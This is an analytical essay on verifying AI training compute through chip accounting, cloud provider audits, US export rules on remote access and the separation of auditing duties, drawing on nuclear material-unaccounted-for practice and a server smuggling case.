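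How useful a remainder is to a developer also depends on how it is spread across chips and time. Two percent of the year's work on 100,000 chips could be the full-time work of 2,000 chips, or the work of the whole fleet for about half an hour a day. Either could support a training run. The same amount scattered over thousands of chips at random moments would be much harder to use. An auditor can distinguish these cases by looking at the remainder for each chip and hour, but not from a yearly total alone.

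### The precedent of nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and the operator of each plant has to account for what it holds. The discrepancy has an official name, material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry that draws on IAEA definitions, gives this formula:

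MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount the plant should have according to its records. A positive MUF means some material appears to be missing. British figures reverse the sign, so an apparent loss is negative, as a minister explained in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament.

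If a store contains only sealed fuel rods, staff can count them, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other figure points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and separates out the plutonium, so staff have to measure liquids and powders as they move through tanks and pipes, and some material sticks to the equipment. At such a plant, the US Department of Energy expects a nonzero MUF even if nobody has taken anything.

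Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its expected error. A plant might start the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receive 3,000, ship 2,900 and find 580 at the end. It should have 600, so its MUF is 20 kilograms. If the typical measurement error is 4 kilograms for each inventory and 10 for each flow, and the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of 4² + 10² + 10² + 4², or about 15 kilograms. Errors of that size would produce a discrepancy of 20 kilograms or more, in either direction, in roughly one year out of five.

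The discrepancy is statistically unremarkable, but it is more than enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the expected error. In this imaginary plant, that is 50 kilograms, or about six significant quantities.

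Real plants have had the same difficulty. The annual check for 2003/04 found 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield, a large reprocessing site in northwest England, according to The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*. This was nearly four significant quantities. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the figure was within international standards for measurement accuracy and most such discrepancies did not reflect real losses. *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) reported no evidence that any plutonium had left the site, and said the missing material might never have existed. Frank Barnaby, a nuclear-weapons expert interviewed by Ball, thought this was irrelevant.

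Both views can be right. The discrepancy was not a good reason to suspect a theft, but the accounts could not have ruled one out.

Missing nuclear material sometimes turns up later. At Dounreay in Scotland, where the uranium accounts had also failed to balance for years, workers dismantling an old fuel plant found 2.29 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reported that some of the unexplained uranium had been in ventilation ducts and equipment. A verifier of compute could not expect a similar discovery, because a calculation leaves no residue in the chip that anyone can weigh later. A secret model would still exist as a file, but files are small and easy to copy or hide.

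### The expected error of a compute account

Under the same statistical standard, the verifier's expected error for compute must be at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to give a 95 percent chance of noticing a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 100,000 chips, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. That is 0.24 percent of the fleet's yearly work. For a million chips, the limit is 0.024 percent.

Errors that vary independently from chip to chip mostly cancel out across a large fleet. If each counter were wrong by about 5 percent, some high and some low, the total for 100,000 chips would be off by only about 0.016 percent. An error that affects every chip in the same way remains in the total. If the verifier allows a recomputation ratio of 1.21 when the true ratio is 1.20, it overestimates the work explained by declared jobs by about 0.8 percent across the fleet, which would be enough to hide a run at the EU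 threshold. Once chips have reliable counters, most of the uncertainty is likely to come from the declared jobs.

IAEA agreements require inspectors to report the amount unaccounted for in each accounting area, together with the limits of accuracy. A compute record could likewise include the unaccounted-for remainder and its margin of error. Other governments would learn much more from "a remainder of 0.6 percent, give or take 0.5" than from "within tolerance".

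The verifier should also add up the remainders over several periods. If measurements are unbiased, an honest developer's remainder should be negative about as often as it is positive, and the probability of eight positive quarters in a row is 1 in 256. Such a run suggests that either the method has a constant bias, which the verifier should correct, or somebody is regularly hiding compute within the margin of error.

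### Seals, cameras and sampling

Accounting is the fundamental measure in IAEA agreements, but the agreements add containment and surveillance because measurements alone leave too much room for diversion. An unbroken seal on a container shows that the last measurement of its contents still holds, so nobody has to measure them again. Cameras watch for material leaving by routes that the accounts do not cover. Inspectors also check a sample of the operator's measurements, because the operator could otherwise make up figures that balance. These safeguards make measurement error harder to exploit, although they do not reduce it.

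Accountants may still have to explain why the books do not balance. In *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attributed discrepancies in nuclear material inventories mainly to the uncertainty of repeated measurements during complex processes, and said the figures showed no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft.

For compute, the pods with slow network links are the closest thing to a sealed container. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips are in such pods, under seal and on camera, the verifier can leave them out of the balance. The other 40,000 do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A hidden run at the EU threshold would be 2 percent of that, compared with 0.8 percent of the total for all 100,000 chips, so the verifier's measurements could be two and a half times less precise.

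Cameras inside a data center could show whether anybody had removed chips, added new ones or changed the network cables. Many data centers already have cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors would more likely install their own. IAEA inspectors review images from tamper-evident cameras on site, which avoids sending them out of a sensitive facility. The owners of those facilities may inspect a random sample of the measuring devices for hidden functions, and Baker and colleagues would give data center owners the same right.

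Sampling for compute means re-running randomly chosen parts of declared jobs. As with hashed usage records, the verifier should choose the parts only after the developer has committed to its declarations.

Power meters could provide another total to compare with the counters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting meters that could verify each chip's energy use over time, but not what the chip computed. Converting energy into operations is imprecise because the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic and temperature. A meter might still expose a chip that drew full power for a week while its counter hardly moved, but it would be of little use for telling whether a remainder was 0.5 percent or 0.8 percent.

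### Chips missing from the register

An unregistered chip causes no discrepancy, because both its use and its capacity are missing from the account. If a developer has 102,000 chips and registers 100,000, the other 2,000 can do 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year and the accounts will still balance. Better counters on the registered chips will not reveal that computation.

Inspectors can count chips, which they can't do with plutonium in solution. The register should therefore meet the standard for fuel rods, where any discrepancy needs an explanation. Inspectors could visit a data center, read each chip's unique identifier and compare the list with the register.

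Inspectors who ask to see a random sample of registered chips may notice that some are missing, but their sample will never include an unregistered chip. To find unregistered chips, they have to start from another source, such as the chip factories' records, or go to a data center and check the chips there against the register.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory, and relying on this more than on searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to monitor. A hidden data center may be hard to detect, particularly if a developer spreads a training run over many small sites. Factories would register the chips they make, buyers would record each transfer, and inspectors would watch data center exits for chips leaving without a record.

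Even small gaps in such a system matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One percent of those, or 15,000 to 20,000 chips, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two to three weeks if they performed like the imaginary chip.

Chips that companies bought before the register existed are another difficulty. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could trace many of them, but probably not all. Inspectors would also look for hidden rooms by checking a building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They would rely partly on employees to report violations, since building and running a large secret site takes many people.

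A developer could also combine the two methods and do half of a hidden run on unregistered chips and half within the remainder. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin, for example by halving the threshold for each check. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, the verifier would aim to keep the remainder below 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the number of unregistered chips below about 400, which is a very strict limit when chips ship by the million.

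### When the remainder is too large

An excessive remainder is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation. It may come from a misjudged recomputation ratio, a faulty counter or a job someone forgot to declare. Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response, beginning with a request for clarification. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts from both sides have been useful for this because they can settle technical misunderstandings before they become political disputes.

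If the explanation is not convincing, the verifier could concentrate on the site or weeks with the largest remainder, re-running more of the declared jobs, inspecting more chips and interviewing more employees. The IAEA sometimes responds to an ambiguous result by having a plant's whole inventory measured again, which is slow and expensive. For compute, inspectors could recount the chips and reread their counters, but they could not measure the past work itself.

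After that, the developer could let the verifier's tests reveal more detail, or let selected people examine the code directly. This might settle the matter, but it would sacrifice confidentiality that the rest of the system was meant to protect. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on the registered chips, but it could be very expensive for an honest developer, and unregistered chips would keep running.

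## Cloud providers' compute reports: who checks the totals

Full compute accounting would require either trusted counters in the chips or inspectors with wide access to data centers. Cloud providers already keep a rougher record, because they bill customers for the chips they rent out. Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit based on these records. It needs no new hardware, and they think it could start within about a year.

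The reports take their accounting method from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which treats providers as intermediaries that can keep records and report to regulators. Under the 2023 US executive order, providers were to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their services to train a frontier model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that a provider can tell from a customer's request how much compute the customer wants, without looking at code or data. It is harder to establish what the customer uses the compute for, and some providers sell services that make it technically impossible for them to look.

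### How the provisioning audit works

The provider starts with its billing records and its allocation logs, which show which chips each customer had and when. For each customer, it then calculates:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

A customer that rents 2,000 of the imaginary chips from earlier sections for 90 days, at 40 percent utilization, uses about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider adds up the compute used by the customer's jobs and compares the chip-hours behind them with the hours it billed, which should be 4.32 million. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total compute to BIS, the US export-control agency, or to an accredited auditor.

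A provider that cannot measure utilization may assume a default value or estimate it from power use. Comparing the hours with the bill does not test this figure. If the provider entered 30 percent instead of 40, the total would fall to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hours would still match the bill. The report should list the hours and the utilization separately so an auditor can see which part is an estimate.

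The bill is also a weak check on the hours, because the provider writes both records. It could leave a job out of its logs, send no bill and collect the money through a different contract. A cloud company that trains its own models has no customer to bill for that work, so the report would need a separate line for in-house use.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness. By "medium" they mean it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not tests. To limit the intrusion, they would audit only customers in high-risk jurisdictions who use more than a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter.

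A customer can stay below such a limit by using several providers. If it splits 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work equally among three, each provider reports only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This works only if the providers can tell that they have the same customer, which the customer could hide by using three shell companies. The totals therefore have to be grouped by ultimate owner, which requires thorough checks on who controls each customer. Even then, some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need too little compute to stand out.

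### Changes in US law since July 2026

In July 2026, US export law did not regulate cloud access directly. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service fell outside the export rules. It was unsettled whether a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one in a third country.

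An interim US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries also count. TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

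Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across them. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after it has installed the chips. Operators that already served them when the rule came out have 90 days to get a license.

The threshold limits how much capacity a customer has at one time, not how much computation the customer performs over time. A customer could rent 700 of the imaginary chips, which are about as fast as H100s, and run them at 40 percent utilization for three years. The customer would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold for a single model, without ever exceeding 12 million TPP. Avellar and Grunewald likewise consider capacity the right measure for capping what providers may supply, and cumulative FLOP the right measure for limiting training runs.

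The record-keeping under the new rule mostly concerns who the customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers' ownership, and a refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve. Five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licenses for advanced chips, but recipients with US headquarters are exempt. The exemption requires reports, though lawyers disagree about who must file them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster assigns the reports to whoever exports or transfers the chips.

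The rule also removed a reporting duty. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created a program that required approved data centers to keep inventory logs and report every six months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the programs the new rule abolished. None of the law firms mentions a duty to report how many FLOP each customer used, so the provisioning audit remains a proposal.

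The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate remote access. By mid-November the House had passed that bill but the Senate had not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December congressional leaders approved attaching other measures to the annual defense bill. One would restrict Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips, and another would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, but neither was law at that point.

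Two other initiatives come closer to provider reporting. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would give an auditor an upper limit on how much compute a Malaysian provider could have supplied, but would not show who had used it.

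### What signed reports would add

Signed usage reports would give the auditor a total that does not come from the provider's books. If the provider in the example above reported 30 percent utilization when the true figure was 40, the auditor could see from the chips' counters that the report left out a quarter of the work. The counters would also include the provider's own training runs and any jobs it had neither logged nor billed.

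A usage report does not name the customer, so the auditor would still need the provider's allocation log to work out whose jobs ran on which chips. The provider could falsify that log. For example, it could reassign 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a customer near a limit to one far below it, and the site's total would still match the chips' counters. Showing each customer its own entry would help, since an honest customer would object to work it never ordered, but it would not help if the same person secretly controlled both customers.

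If auditors had both kinds of record, a provider would have to falsify the allocation log to match every chip's counter in order to hide a job. Today it only has to make its own two sets of records agree. Since no chip on sale has a secure meter, auditors would have to start with those records.

### Replica servers and physical sampling

The records may also describe chips that are no longer there, as in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme mentioned earlier. One of the three men charged in March 2026 was a co-founder of Super Micro. Allegedly, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and the conspirators had them repackaged and sent on. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports sales of $2.5 billion under the alleged scheme, with servers worth more than $510 million diverted to China.

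The replicas left for inspectors allegedly numbered in the thousands. Camera footage showed workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to the replicas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Super Micro was not a defendant and said the alleged conduct violated its policies.

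An auditor comparing the orders with the invoices, or an inspector counting the stickers, could have found nothing wrong. BIS would also have had trouble knowing how many chips to expect at the site, because its export records show how many a company has received over time but not how many should be in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

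They recommend checking serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its cryptographic key. Testing a random sample this way would be far more informative than reading every label. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If 10 percent of a group that size were replicas, testing 29 servers at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent were replicas, the same chance would require about 280 tests.

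A replica could contain a small computer that forwards the inspector's question to the real chip in another country and returns the signed answer. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from the network and plug in a trusted laptop before asking. The laptop could also read the chip's usage counter. Comparing that reading with the provider's records for the same chip would test both the inventory and the reported total.

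Avellar and Grunewald also propose that inspectors check company representatives' credentials against a list submitted in advance. This might have exposed the fake law-firm assistant, unless the company had put that name on the list.

### Choosing an auditor

Chip makers have the best technical knowledge for checking the totals. NVIDIA knows what its chips' counters measure, and its monitoring software will soon be compulsory for many cloud providers outside the United States. It can also refuse to sell chips, and NDTV Profit reports that it will no longer supply buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. This limit is loose, since a provider with 100,000 GPUs could rent 50,000 to Chinese firms, while the new US rule requires a license above about 750.

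However, a chip maker that reports a violation may lose a good customer, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. The alleged front company in the Super Micro case accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Smugglers can also recruit individual employees. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at NVIDIA, who allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal server exports (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica). Petrie would rather not let chip makers decide who gets a license, and the case against letting them audit how customers use a license is at least as strong.

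Unlike a chip maker, a licensing authority would have the legal power to demand records, inspect sites and punish a provider that refused. But the US authority, BIS, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would fully close these gaps. A Senate bill described in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* would let BIS hire specialists from outside the civil service, but no more than 25 at a time.

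The authority would also be reviewing the results of its own decisions. If it had licensed a provider that turned out to be a front for smugglers, a thorough audit would embarrass it. Political pressure is another risk. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. The Treasury or the Council could also give instructions to an audit office inside BIS, such as to leave a favored company alone.

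Accredited private firms could hire the necessary specialists and take on more work than BIS can. They would get access through a contract or as a condition of an export license. The usual weakness is that the audited company pays the auditor and can choose a more lenient one the next year. DigiNotar, a company that issued digital certificates, was breached in 2011 despite yearly independent audits. The authority could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a fee shared by all providers.

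BIS has no system for accrediting auditors, though Avellar and Grunewald point to a separate proposal for one by Aarne and Grunewald. California has gone further with auditors of AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluation, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 covers how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. As a bill, AB 1405 allowed a state agency to investigate violations, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General, according to a digest published by CalMatters.

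A registry like this would be useful for compute audits, which the California laws do not appear to cover. The March 2026 text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. An auditor registered to evaluate such systems would not necessarily have a reason to count a data center's chip-hours or a right to see its billing records.

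Rival states have the strongest incentive to find each other's violations, and a large state could afford the auditors. Access would be the main difficulty, because each government would suspect the other's auditors of spying. The auditors might also exaggerate an innocent discrepancy to gain an advantage in other negotiations. Bribing them would be hard, but their government could overlook a violation in return for a concession elsewhere, or because it was committing a similar one itself.

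The public could check the figures in an open log. Journalists, researchers and competing companies have different interests, so it would be hard to silence them all. But they could see only what companies were willing to publish, and could not enter a data center. They might also fail to look, as Cloudflare did with the false certificates for its own address.

These auditors could make up for one another's weaknesses if each had a different task. An accredited firm could check a provider's records in detail, and the authority could then repeat a random sample of the firm's work. Under a treaty, inspectors from the other country could help choose which chips to test and watch the tests. The public log would contain each batch's signed root and, where confidentiality allows, its total, so that any later change to the figures could be detected.

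### Separation of duties

In Avellar and Grunewald's audit, the provider keeps the logs, calculates the FLOP and adds up the totals. The auditor does only the final review, so a provider and an auditor working together could report any figure they liked. A record based on chip licenses and signed reports would allow the work to be divided into four separate duties: issuing licenses, logging licenses and reports, adding up the reports, and auditing the result.

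| Duties under one owner | What the owner could do |
|---|---|
| Issuing and logging | License a friend's chips and keep those licenses out of the log that others see |
| Issuing and adding | License extra chips and leave their reports out of the total |
| Issuing and auditing | Approve its own improper licenses, or threaten to withhold licenses from a company that complains |
| Logging and adding | Drop inconvenient reports before closing a batch, then publish a root and a total that agree |
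| Logging and auditing | Alter the log and certify that it is intact |
| Adding and auditing | Publish a false total and certify it as correct |

The auditor should not share an owner with whoever performs any of the other three duties, because it would then be checking its owner's work. Issuing and logging should also have different owners. Independent witnesses make it harder to keep a second version of the log, but an issuing authority that also ran the log would need to corrupt only the witnesses, rather than both the witnesses and a separate log operator.

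Adding up the reports is the easiest duty to combine with another, because outsiders can catch most cheating in it. Suppose the licensing authority also did the adding, and it licensed 1,000 extra chips but left out their reports. An independent auditor could find the missing chips by comparing the license log with the list of reporting chips. If the log operator did the adding, outsiders could detect a wrong sum from the subtotals in the Merkle tree, and could usually detect dropped reports from gaps in the chips' sequence numbers.

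Three separate parties would therefore be enough, with one issuing licenses, one keeping the log and adding up the readings, and one auditing. The log operator seems better suited to adding up the readings than the licensing authority. An authority that saw every company's readings could use them when deciding who gets the next license, unless a method such as DAP hid them.

Chip makers and cloud providers should hold none of the four duties, because they supply the evidence everyone else relies on. For instance, a chip maker that was also the auditor could install firmware that undercounts compute and then vouch for the reports.

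Separate companies can still depend on the same agency. If BIS issued the export licenses and could grant or revoke auditors' accreditation, a private auditor might hesitate to criticize a BIS decision. A body that answers to Congress could accredit the auditors instead. Between rival states, that would not be enough, because one government could pressure every organization in its territory. Each state would need its own people in all four duties, with neither side able to approve a license, a log root or a total alone.
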